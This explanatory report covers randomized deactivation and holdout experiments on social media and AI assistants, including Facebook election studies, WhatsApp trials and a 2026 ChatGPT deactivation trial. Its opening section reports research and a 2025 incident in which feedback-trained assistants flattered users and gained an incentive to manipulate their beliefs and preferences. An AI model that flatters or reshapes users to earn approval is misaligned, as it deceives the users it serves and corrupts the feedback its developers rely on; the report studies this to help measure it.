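# Randomized holdout and deactivation experiments as baselines for AI influence on people

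## What a comparison group measures and why training would need one

Randomized holdout and deactivation experiments measure how a digital service changes the people who use it. Researchers randomly assign some participants to go without the service, or to use a different version of it, and later compare the groups' beliefs, attitudes, tastes or habits. They have used these experiments to study social media, recommender systems (the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees) and, more recently, AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The baseline is what participants who used the service would have believed, wanted or done if it had not influenced them. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers estimate it from the outcomes of the comparison group, the people who went without the service.

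The baseline also matters outside social science, because developers train many of these systems on reactions from the same people the systems influence. Recommenders learn from clicks and other signs of engagement, and assistants learn partly from ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely. In an April 2025 update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to those signals. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger.

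Training of this kind can raise a system's score because the system gets better at serving people as they are, or because it changes them into people who are easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain why a recommender trained for long-term engagement would tend to shift tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, either because more material exists for them or because people with one strong liking engage more than people with lukewarm ones. The usual engagement scores don't penalize moving users toward those tastes, so a recommender that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still score well as long as that person stayed engaged. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, identify a similar incentive to make users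 more predictable, since a recommender performs better when it can predict their preferences. The system doesn't have to plan any of this, because training reinforces whatever behavior earned a reward.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A system optimized for a reward signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal, and when the source is a person, the system can influence that person's emotions, beliefs and preferences. They used simulated users, so their results are better evidence of how the incentive works than of how strong it is in real life. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, "may reward models for manipulating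 users".

Measuring satisfaction over a longer period does not solve this problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would catch answers that users come to regret, but not a change that leaves them contented.

Usage records also can't establish whether an assistant changed a user. Suppose a woman spends a month asking an assistant about her brother, each time in harsher terms, and gives every answer a thumbs-up. Her brother may have behaved badly that month, or the assistant's sympathetic replies may have made the quarrel worse. The log could look the same in both cases, because a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about repeated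 choices in general. Typical training data cover even less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that developers usually collect preferences in single interactions. A change that builds up over weeks is hard to see in any one of them.

To discount the approval an assistant wins by changing a user's opinion of her brother, a developer would have to know how that opinion would have developed without the assistant. Training would therefore need a baseline, and formal proposals for such training, including those of Farquhar and colleagues, depend on some estimate of it.

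### Why before-and-after comparison fails

People change whether or not they use an AI system, so questioning them before they take it up and again some months later, though the cheapest method, does not isolate the system's influence. Evaluation researchers call it "history" when an outside event changes the outcome and "maturation" when people develop on their own. A study that follows a single group cannot separate either from the effect of the treatment, a weakness that the *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research* notes in trials of therapy.

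Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a person who takes an aspirin for a headache, which then goes away. The person's condition before the aspirin doesn't show what would have happened without it, because the headache might have gone away by itself in the meantime, in which case the aspirin did nothing. The before-and-after comparison is right if the headache would have persisted without the aspirin, but no data can test that assumption.

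Random assignment avoids the problem for groups. If researchers flip a coin to decide who keeps an assistant and who gives it up, the two groups start out alike on average, even in traits the researchers never thought to measure. Both groups then live through the same events, such as an election or a winter, so any drift those events cause appears in both and cancels when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

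Estimating a treatment's effect requires comparing the groups with each other. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* (where "baseline" means the measurement at the start of a trial), criticized testing each group's change separately and calling a treatment effective when only the treated group's change is statistically significant. Suppose a treatment does nothing, both groups drift upward, and each group's test has probability P of detecting the drift. The chance that exactly one test is significant is 2P(1 − P), which reaches 50 percent when P is one half. A valid test at the conventional threshold would give a false positive 5 percent of the time. In their simulation of 10,000 such trials, with P at 0.75, 37 percent had exactly one significant change.

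### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write the comparison down with two potential outcomes for each person. For person i, Yᵢ(1) is the outcome with the system and Yᵢ(0) is the outcome without it, at the same moment. The individual effect is the difference between them:

τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

The baseline is Y(0), and the average effect, τ, is the mean of the individual effects across the group. Each person lives through only one of the two conditions, so nobody can observe an individual effect. The average effect can still be estimated, because it equals the mean of all the Y(1)s minus the mean of all the Y(0)s, and a randomly chosen part of the group gives a fair estimate of each mean.

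The difference between treated and untreated people depends on how the treatment was assigned as well as on its effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes a simulation of 500 patients in which the treatment does harm, lowering scores by about half a point on average. When a perfect doctor, who knows the effect on each patient, treats only those the treatment does not harm, the treated group scores 2.17 points above the untreated group. When a doctor assigns the treatment by coin flip, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. People who decide for themselves whether to use an AI assistant may have some sense of what it does for them, which makes them more like the perfect doctor's patients. A comparison of users with non-users would then reflect who chose to use the assistant as well as the assistant's effect.

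The notation also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on who else has the system, and that "with the system" means one definite thing. The first assumption fails when, for example, friends pass on what they saw in their feeds, a problem statisticians call interference. The second may not hold for an assistant, because one participant may spend a month asking it tax questions and another discussing personal problems.

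### Reading an estimate

An invented trial illustrates how the published numbers are calculated. Two thousand regular users of an AI assistant sign up, and a lottery assigns 1,000 to keep it and 1,000 to give it up for four weeks. At the end, everyone rates from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that their city should build more housing. The average is 54 for those assigned to keep the assistant and 52 for those assigned to give it up. The 2-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied.

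Now suppose that everyone assigned to keep the assistant used it, but 200 of the 1,000 people assigned to stop kept using it too. The lottery didn't change how those 200 used the assistant, so it presumably didn't change their opinions, and the gap must come from the other 800. Dividing the 2-point gap by 0.8 gives 2.5 points, the average effect on people whose behavior the assignment changed. This is the complier effect, which economists call the local average treatment effect.

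The division is valid only if the assignment affects opinions solely through use of the assistant. Resentment at losing the assistant, or pleasure at the payment, could break that condition. The division also requires that nobody does the opposite of what the lottery asks. Even then, the figure describes only compliers. The 200 who would not stop might be the people the assistant influences most, and the trial cannot show how they would have answered without it.

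Whether 2 points is a large effect depends on how much people's answers differ to begin with. If the standard deviation (SD) of the answers, a measure of their spread, is 20 points, the intention-to-treat effect is 2/20, or 0.1 SD. This conversion lets a reader compare a result on a 100-point scale with one on a seven-point scale.

The estimate also depends on chance, because another random draw would have divided the participants differently. With these numbers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals built this way would contain the true average effect. Dividing both ends by 0.8 gives a good approximation of the interval for the complier effect, 0.3 to 4.7 points. The estimate and its uncertainty grow by the same factor, so either both intervals contain zero or neither does. Neither interval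 gives the range of individual effects, because the average would be 2 points whether everyone moved by 2 or one person in ten moved by 20 and the rest did not move.

Participants comply to different degrees. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) scored each person by how far their share of days on the platform fell below the average in the group that kept its accounts. Someone who never used the platform scored 1, and someone who used it on half as many days as that average scored 0.5. Their main estimates are therefore complier effects that account for partial compliance. Because deactivation studies define the treatment as giving up the service, the sign of these estimates has to be reversed to read them as effects of using it.

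### The designs

Researchers create the difference between the groups in several ways:

- A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen users to stop using a service for a set period. Allcott and colleagues asked one group to leave for six weeks and the other for just one, so that both went through the same steps and differed only in the length of the absence and the payment. This lowers the risk that one group drops out more often, or that its members answer as they think the researchers would like. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applied the same device to AI assistants, with fourteen days against one and a browser extension that blocked the assistants' websites.
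- An assigned-access trial works in the other direction. Researchers give randomly chosen people a system to use for some days or weeks, while the others get nothing or a different tool.
- In a holdout, a platform randomly keeps some users off a feature or an algorithm, often for a long time.
- A feed swap randomly assigns users to an algorithmic feed or a chronological one.
- In a reranking experiment everyone keeps the same feed, but for a random part of the group the researchers move certain posts up or down, or remove them.
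- In a persuasion trial, participants talk with an AI system that argues for a position, and researchers compare their opinions afterward with those of people who did not hear the case.

### What the comparison group gets instead

An estimate measures a different effect depending on what the comparison group did. In a persuasion trial on the housing question, again with invented averages, agreement might be 60 after a chat in which a new model argues for building, 59 after an older model argues the same case, 55 after a placebo chat with the new model about gardening, and 54 among people who had no chat.

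The new model's effect is 6 points when measured against the untreated group. That figure includes the effects of everything in the session, including time spent with a chatbot and any wish to please the researchers. The effect is 5 points when measured against the placebo conversation. Both groups chatted with the same model, so this figure comes closer to isolating the effect of the argument. The effect is 1 point when measured against the older model, because this comparison captures only what the new model adds. A developer who saw only the last figure might conclude that the new model has little influence on people.

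A feed swap also compares two versions of a system, because a chronological feed still determines what people see first. The A/B tests in which companies try a new model on a small number of users make the same kind of comparison. OpenAI ran one before the April 2025 release and found the results encouraging. The metrics it lists for such tests are thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, none of which measures whether the users themselves changed.

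## Paying people to leave social media

Most people who want a social media account already have one, so researchers usually study the effects of social media by taking it away from users rather than giving it to newcomers. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) did this with Facebook before the 2018 US midterm elections, and later deactivation experiments largely follow its design.

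The researchers recruited 2,743 American users through ads on Facebook. The ads promised $30 for a study of internet browsing and did not mention quitting, which lowered the risk of attracting mainly people with strong feelings about the site. Each recruit named the lowest payment they would accept for deactivating their account for four weeks, under rules that made an honest answer the best strategy. The researchers randomly divided the 61 percent who named less than $102 into two groups. They offered one group $102 to stay off Facebook until just after the election, and the other group carried on as usual. They checked public profile pages to see who had deactivated. Compliance was above 90 percent, and fewer than 2 percent of participants missed the final survey.

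Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook for four weeks lowered an index of news knowledge by 0.19 SD and an index of political polarization by 0.16 SD. The fall in polarization looks large compared with the 0.38 SD rise in a different index of American polarization between 1996 and 2018. Views on policy became less polarized. Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and the other, also fell, but the change was not distinguishable from zero. Well-being improved by 0.09 SD, and they detected no change in voter turnout.

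### The 2020 election experiments

Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, two of the study's four authors, then led a much larger version with researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They ran parallel experiments on the two platforms before the 2020 presidential election. Meta paid the costs, and some of its employees were co-authors. The academics took no pay from the company for the project and had the final say over the analysis plan and the text. Meta could not block publication.

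Meta placed invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users. Of these, 673,388 clicked, and 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate for the sums offered. The final sample was the 19,857 people, about one in 530 of those invited, who completed the first survey, had usable platform records and spent more than 15 minutes a day on Facebook. On Instagram, 2.6 million invitations produced 15,585 participants, about one in 170.

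The study offered a random 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the other 73 percent $25 to stay off for one. The comparison group was larger because each person in it cost a sixth as much, which made the estimates more precise for the same budget. Meta began deactivating participants' accounts on September 23. It restored the comparison group's accounts a week later and the rest on November 4, the day after the election. Participants could still use Messenger and WhatsApp. They could also log back in early and stay in the study, but they would lose the payment.

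In 2018 the comparison group kept using social media as usual. In 2020 the comparison group left for a week, which made the two groups' experiences more alike. But the 2020 experiment therefore compares six weeks away with one, so its estimates describe the effect of five additional weeks. Any lasting effect of the first week cancels out because both groups experienced it.

### Effects on politics

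Allcott and colleagues specified eight main outcomes in advance. The table shows the complier effects of leaving on seven of them, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets where the paper's text reports them. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if leaving had no effect.

| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 SD (p < 0.01) | −0.090 SD (p < 0.01) |
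| Political knowledge, overall | −0.033 SD (−0.069 to 0.003) | 0.011 SD (−0.028 to 0.050) |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 SD (−0.062 to −0.000) | −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Issue polarization | interval within ±0.04 SD | interval within ±0.04 SD |
| Perceived legitimacy of the election | interval within ±0.04 SD | interval within ±0.04 SD |
| Turnout | interval within about ±1.6 percentage points | interval within about ±1.6 percentage points |
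| Trump vote (Trump 1, Biden −1, other or none 0) | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.005) | 0.011 (−0.012 to 0.034) |

Researchers who test many outcomes will get some low p-values by chance. Under the plan, a result was therefore significant only if its q-value, which adjusts for the number of tests, was below 0.05. The Facebook intervals for affective polarization (q = 0.19) and the Trump vote (q = 0.076) exclude zero but fail this stricter test.

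The clearest effect was a fall in political participation. The index counts six activities, such as attending a protest or giving money to a candidate, and most of the fall came from posting about politics and signing petitions online. Part of that fall is nearly automatic, since people who are off Facebook can't post there.

The overall knowledge result for Facebook is near zero because two changes partly offset each other. People who left became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 SD (p < 0.01). They may also have become better at telling true statements from misinformation, by 0.042 SD (p = 0.012, which implies an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07), but the q-value for this change is 0.132. Belief in three false statements fell, including the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots were cast in the election. Both changes are small compared with the gap between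 college graduates and other participants, which exceeded half an SD on each measure. Still, a platform can apparently make its users both better informed about the news and more misinformed, which a single knowledge score would not show.

The polarization estimates are consistent only with small effects. Affective polarization among Americans has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the Facebook estimate equals about a year and a half of that growth. Issue polarization is the distance between the two parties' supporters on questions such as immigration and policing. The confidence interval for it rules out a fall close to the 0.10 SD that the 2018 study found.

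Leaving Facebook would change the Trump vote by 0.026 if it led 1.3 percent of Trump voters to switch to Biden, or 2.6 percent of them to stay home. An effect that large could matter in a close election, but there is reason to doubt it, because leaving lowered participants' favorability toward Trump by only 0.013 standard deviations. Based on the relationship between favorability and votes in the comparison group, this would predict a change in the vote of about 0.008.

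Missing answers are unlikely to explain the main results. Between 9 and 14 percent of participants skipped the final survey, and people in the six-week group were about 2 percentage points more likely to complete it. The researchers calculated that even if the extra dropouts were as unrepresentative as possible, the effects on participation and the Facebook effect on the Trump vote would not reach zero.

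### From the offer to the effect of leaving

Because some people in the six-week group kept logging in, the complier effects in the table are larger than the plain differences between the groups. Before the experiment, about 90 percent of participants used their platform on any given day. During the five weeks when only one group was away, the comparison group returned to nearly that level, while 15 to 20 percent of the six-week group used the platform on a typical day. Taking the lower figure, assignment to the long absence reduced daily use by

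(0.90 − 0.15) / 0.90 ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent.

The regression behind the published estimates uses each person's compliance score, where 1 means no use at all. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same participants, reports that assignment raised this score by 0.871 on Facebook and 0.893 on Instagram. These figures are slightly higher than the 83 percent, which comes from rounded daily rates without the regression's weights and adjustments.

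Multiplying a complier effect by the matching figure recovers the intention-to-treat effect. For participation:

- Facebook: −0.167 × 0.871 ≈ −0.145 SD
- Instagram: −0.090 × 0.893 ≈ −0.080 SD

With the rougher 0.83, the Facebook figure would be −0.139 SD. The −0.145 SD is the estimated effect of offering such users $150 to stay away instead of $25 to stay away for a single week. The −0.167 SD is the estimated effect of staying away on people whom the money persuaded to do so. The last two estimates are close because most people complied. If assignment had cut use by only 30 percent, the same effect on compliers would have produced a difference of 0.05 SD between the groups.

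The calculation also counts halving the number of days a person used Facebook as half the treatment, which may be wrong. If one visit a week were enough for Facebook to have its full effect, people who only cut back would have added nothing to the difference between the groups but would still have raised the average compliance score. The published figure would then understate the effect of leaving completely.

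### Where the time went

The measured effect of giving up Facebook includes the effect of whatever people do with the time instead. The 2018 participants freed up an average of 60 minutes a day. They reported spending less time on other social media and more on offline activities, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their total time on news fell by 15 percent.

In 2020, some participants let the researchers track their phones, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memory. The 2025 paper covers every app and handles missing data better than the 2024 paper. In its results, leaving Facebook cut time in the Facebook app by 37 minutes a day but total app time by only 9, so about three quarters of the freed time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram cut time in that app by 20 minutes a day and did not significantly change total app time. Participants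 spent a few more minutes a day on each of Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. The 2024 paper counted only other social apps and news apps, where the added time equaled about 26 percent of the comparison group's usual Facebook time and 57 percent of its usual Instagram time.

These numbers affect how to interpret the small polarization effects. Much of the experiment compares using Facebook with using several other apps slightly more, and some of those apps also use recommenders to choose what people see. If Facebook and its replacements polarized people equally, the experiment would find no effect even though both were polarizing. Participants who left Facebook also didn't make up the lost political news elsewhere. They reported getting political information about once a week less often than the comparison group, which averaged 26 times a week.

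The experiments also made people want the service less afterward. Several weeks after the 2018 study ended, those who had left were spending about 22 percent less time in the Facebook app than the comparison group, and 5 percent still had deactivated accounts after nine weeks. The payment they asked for another four weeks away fell by up to 14 percent. In 2020, average time was 23 percent lower on Facebook and 15 percent lower on Instagram over the nearly two months after the payments ended. Using Facebook may be partly a habit that a month away weakens, or people may have learned that they liked life without it more than they had expected.

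### Emotional state

Participants in the 2020 experiments also reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Six weeks off Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD (interval roughly 0.03 to 0.09). For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 SD (roughly 0.01 to 0.07), but it was not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests (q = 0.139).

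An improvement of 0.060 SD would move the median person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The average psychological intervention in a review of 419 trials improved well-being by 0.27 SD, more than four times as much. But the effect looks larger when compared with the dip in mood around the election. The comparison group's mood was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse then than before or after, and leaving either platform offset more than half of the average dip.

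Allcott and colleagues also looked for groups that benefited more. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD after leaving Instagram, while every other group of Instagram users improved by less than half as much. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger users. The researchers made several such comparisons and had not registered them in advance, so the differences need confirmation.

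Seven earlier trials of giving up social media for at least a week had found improvements of between 0.02 and 0.47 SD. The precision-weighted average was 0.11 SD, but the trials' confidence intervals were on average 4.6 times as wide as the one for Facebook in 2020. When Allcott and colleagues used their own data to imitate non-randomized studies, by comparing different users or by following the same people over time, the results were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Tracking each user's mood and use, even with detailed platform records, would therefore have been a poor substitute for the comparison group.

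### Bosnia and Cyprus

In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) expected leaving Facebook to improve relations between ethnic groups. They ran their trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina in July 2019, during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide, when online arguments about the war intensify. Half of the participants deactivated their accounts for seven days.

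People who left Facebook had worse attitudes toward other ethnic groups than those who stayed, scoring 0.24 SD lower on an index of regard for these groups (interval about −0.45 to −0.03). The drop was concentrated in ethnically homogeneous towns, and leaving had no effect in mixed towns. Participants who left reported spending more time with friends and family. In a homogeneous town, that probably means more time with members of their own group, when the war was a likely subject of conversation. Facebook may have been one of the few places where some of them encountered people from other groups. The researchers also checked whether conciliatory news on Facebook that week could explain the result, but found that most articles on the leading news pages emphasized divisions.

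This explanation fits the results, but the researchers developed it after seeing them, and only 353 people completed the trial. About 60 percent of the people contacted and assigned to leave completed the final survey, compared with 75 percent of those assigned to stay. People willing to leave for a week may differ from those willing to continue as usual, although the dropouts in the two groups looked similar on the traits the researchers had measured. The trial also excluded participants who reactivated their accounts and ignored a warning, so its intention-to-treat estimate doesn't include everyone who was assigned to a group.

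The team then repeated the design in Cyprus and found no detectable average effect on ethnic attitudes (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023, *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*). The effect again differed between people in ethnically homogeneous and mixed surroundings, but only among those who took part in 2021. The Bosnian result is therefore good evidence that leaving a platform can make attitudes worse, but a weak basis for estimating how often this happens.

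### WhatsApp in Brazil, India and South Africa

WhatsApp users see what their contacts and groups forward rather than a ranked feed. Much of the forwarded material is video, images and audio whose origin is hard to trace. WhatsApp is also harder to give up than Facebook, because many people depend on it for work and family. Ventura (2025), in slides for *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, argues that a trial of complete deactivation would attract volunteers too unusual to learn much from. The WhatsApp trials therefore restricted use without ending it.

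The first, *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), studied more than 700 Brazilians before the 2022 presidential election. People in the treatment group turned off automatic media downloads for three weeks and agreed not to open any media. They later recalled fewer of the false rumors that had circulated, by 0.38 SD, and somewhat fewer true stories. On average they were no better at judging whether the rumors were true, and neither polarization nor well-being changed.

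A developer who knew only that the average effect on judging rumors was zero would have missed opposite changes in two groups. People who had been getting political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumors, while people who had rarely received any became worse.

*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil. Of 2,426 people who enrolled, 2,220 finished. For four weeks, one treatment group avoided media on WhatsApp and another limited its total use of the app to a few minutes a day (10 according to the preprint's abstract, 5 according to Ventura's slides). The comparison group changed its behavior for only three days. According to the abstract, both restrictions reduced people's exposure to misinformation and uncivil political talk,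 but also to political news. Political attitudes did not shift. Well-being improved, especially among people who replaced WhatsApp with offline activities.

### Why the results differ

The most consistent effect of leaving Facebook is lower news knowledge, which fell in both American studies and by 0.27 SD in Bosnia. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a trial around the 2022 French presidential election, had a similar result. Well-being usually improves, though the size varies and the 2022 Brazilian trial found no change. For attitudes toward political opponents and other ethnic groups, the studies found small improvements, no change and, in Bosnia, a worsening.

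Some of this pattern is to be expected. News knowledge depends fairly directly on how much news a person sees. Attitudes also depend on what people already think and on who or what replaces the platform. In Bosnia the replacement seems to have been family and neighbors, and in the United States in 2020 it was mostly other apps.

Leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization in 2018 but not in 2020. Allcott and colleagues suggest this may be because a presidential election fills other channels with politics, so people who leave Facebook escape less of it. They also note that the two surveys asked about different issues. The comparison groups differed too, since only the one in 2020 had spent a week off Facebook.

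Chance accounts for an unknown share of the variation. The Bosnian trial had only 353 participants, and its interval is more than six times as wide as the 2020 Facebook interval for affective polarization. A trial that small can detect only large effects. If researchers and journals favor statistically significant results, the published estimates from small trials will tend to be too large. The small trials' news results agree in direction, and I would put more weight on that than on the exact size of any of them.

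A much larger trial, with more than 8,000 participants in 23 countries, should help separate these explanations. In *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to have people reduce their social media use for two weeks. They will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes between groups and well-being, and test whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. *Nature* provisionally accepted the paper based on its plan, before the main data were collected, so publication does not depend on the results. The team scheduled data collection throughout 2026, with a second review to follow. It has withheld its pilot results because it wants people to predict the outcome first.

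### Who the volunteers stand for

Randomization makes the groups within a trial comparable, but it doesn't make the volunteers resemble everyone else. About 94 percent of the Facebook users whom Meta invited in 2020 never clicked on the invitation, and most of the measured skew arose at that stage. The people who joined were more liberal and more engaged in civic life than the average user. The researchers gave more weight to participants from underrepresented groups, which corrects for traits they measured, such as party and education, but not for traits they didn't, such as how easily a person's friends or feed can sway them.

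The payment also affects who takes part. In 2018, 39 percent of recruits wanted $102 or more to give up Facebook for four weeks and did not enter the experiment. The median price was $100 but the average was $180, so some people wanted far more. Those who ask the most may run a business through the site, depend on it for company or have a habit they can't easily break, and its effect on them could be unusually large or unusually good. Evidence from within the samples doesn't settle which. In 2020, Facebook's effects on participation and on the perceived legitimacy of the election were larger for heavier users, but its effect on mood was not. Writing about Bosnia, Asimovic and colleagues point out that people who use Facebook to spread ethnic hatred would probably not sign up for a study by an American university.

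Experiments that pay people to leave social media give credible estimates for regular users who would leave for a moderate sum, for some weeks, while nearly everyone they know stays. The 2020 estimates are also precise. These estimates can't be generalized to light users, to people who would refuse any payment researchers could afford, or to a country that bans a platform for everyone at once. Trials that pay people to give up AI assistants have the same limits. Deactivation also removes friends' posts, news, ads and the ranking algorithm together, so it can't show which of them caused an effect. To find that out, researchers need experiments that change one part of the service, such as its political ads or the order of its feed, while people stay on the platform.

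## Taking AI assistants away, or assigning them, for weeks

Between May and July 2026, researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon paid regular ChatGPT users to do without AI assistants in an experiment modeled on the Facebook studies. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports that they screened 7,900 Americans on Prolific, a website for paid studies. They invited 1,250 who used ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, browsed with Chrome and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. Of those, 625 entered the experiment.

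The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to two weeks without AI and 319 to a single day. The two-week group earned an $80 bonus if they complied, and the comparison group earned $5.71, one day's pay at the same rate. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone. It could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the researchers had to rely on participants' own reports for that.

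About 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in the conversations the team collected. The experiment therefore tests whether an assistant that people consult about work and shopping also changes their social lives.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Participants filled in one survey beforehand and four during the two weeks, along with short daily questionnaires. The estimates compare how far each group's average moved from its starting level. They are intention-to-treat effects of being assigned two weeks off AI instead of one day. The researchers calculated q-values for only some of the outcomes.

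| Outcome | Effect of leaving | p-value | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.099 SD | 0.028 | none |
| Social support | 0.104 SD | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.183 SD | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.137 SD | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Social interactions, daily reports | 0.153 SD | 0.007 | none |
| Time spent socializing, daily reports | 0.130 SD | 0.077 | none |
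| Time spent working, daily reports | −0.045 SD | 0.576 | none |

The fall in loneliness would move the median person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval, inferred from the p-value, is about −0.19 to −0.01 SD. People who gave up AI also reported more contact with others. The paper's abstract lists time spent socializing among the significant increases, but the average difference over the two weeks was not significant. The gap between the groups widened day by day, and that trend was significant.

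The experiment found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being. But if the mood estimate is about as precise as the loneliness estimate, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 0.06 SD, the amount by which leaving Facebook improved mood in 2020. Working time didn't change either, which is surprising for people who mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, although hours worked don't measure output.

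At the end, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. About 42 percent described improvements, and another 42 percent described little or no change. About 19 percent mentioned seeking out more contact, and 8 percent mentioned asking a person for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as getting recipes from relatives or brainstorming with colleagues. An exploratory analysis linked lower loneliness at the end to more time spent socializing and more satisfying contact a week earlier. But the researchers didn't randomize socializing time or satisfaction, and people who were becoming less lonely for other reasons might also have found their contact more satisfying.

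Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.164 SD (p = 0.016, which implies an interval of roughly −0.30 to −0.03). This is larger than the earlier estimate, but the intervals overlap so much that the effect may not have grown. Only 442 people answered this survey. The two-week group also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, though neither difference had been significant when the two weeks ended.

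### Weak points in the loneliness result

Dropout is the most serious problem. At the end of the two weeks, 86 percent of the two-week group completed the survey, against 74 percent of the comparison group, whose members stood to earn much less. Suppose sociable people in the comparison group were busier and so more likely to stop answering. The people who remained would be lonelier than the group as a whole, and the two-week group would look better even if giving up AI did nothing. Measuring each person's change from their starting point removes stable differences of this kind, but it does not help if people dropped out because of how their social lives were changing.

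By a rough calculation, about 14 percent of the people who finished in the two-week group would have dropped out at the comparison group's completion rate. If those were the least lonely people in the group, removing them would raise its average loneliness by about 0.25 SD, more than twice the reported effect. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, and adjusting for starting levels would shrink the figure. The researchers also reweighted the data to account for dropouts and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for traits they had measured. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, completion rates differed by about 2 percentage points, and the main results held even in the worst case.

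The sample was also small for an effect of this size. The researchers chose it to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, comparing the final answers of 500 people would produce a significant result only about one time in five. Surveying people repeatedly made the estimate about twice as precise, which raises the chance to around 60 percent. At that precision, only estimates larger than about 0.09 SD reach significance, so if the true effect is 0.05 SD, any significant estimate in the right direction must be too large.

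The team did not adjust the loneliness result for multiple tests because it had registered separate predictions about loneliness and emotional state. Adjusting for both tests would raise the p-value from 0.028 to 0.056. The main analysis also departed from the registered plan, which was to compare only the first and last surveys. The team reports that an analysis closer to the plan gave an estimate of similar size and direction.

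Participants knew how long they had agreed to stay off AI, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. In the follow-up survey, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 SD less time with AI than the comparison group. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the groups did not differ significantly in usage. Usage may vary too much between people for a sample that size to reveal the difference, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about the other self-reports.

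Imperfect compliance is less of a worry, because it would normally make the measured effect smaller. Of those who finished in the two-week group, 81 percent never broke the rules. Dividing the loneliness estimate by 0.81 gives a complier effect of about 0.12 SD, or 0.14 SD if everyone who dropped out also kept using AI. The true figure is probably lower, because both calculations treat anyone who broke the rules as if they had never stopped using AI, and a single message to ChatGPT counted as a violation.

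OpenAI paid the participants' compensation through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result is not favorable to its product. The most natural reading of the data is that loneliness fell slightly. Participants also reported more contact with people, which supports this reading, although the same dropout would affect those reports. A larger trial with equal completion rates could show whether the effect is real.

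### Trials that assign an assistant

Researchers who assign an assistant can vary its features, which they can't do by taking one away, but many of their trials give every group some kind of AI.

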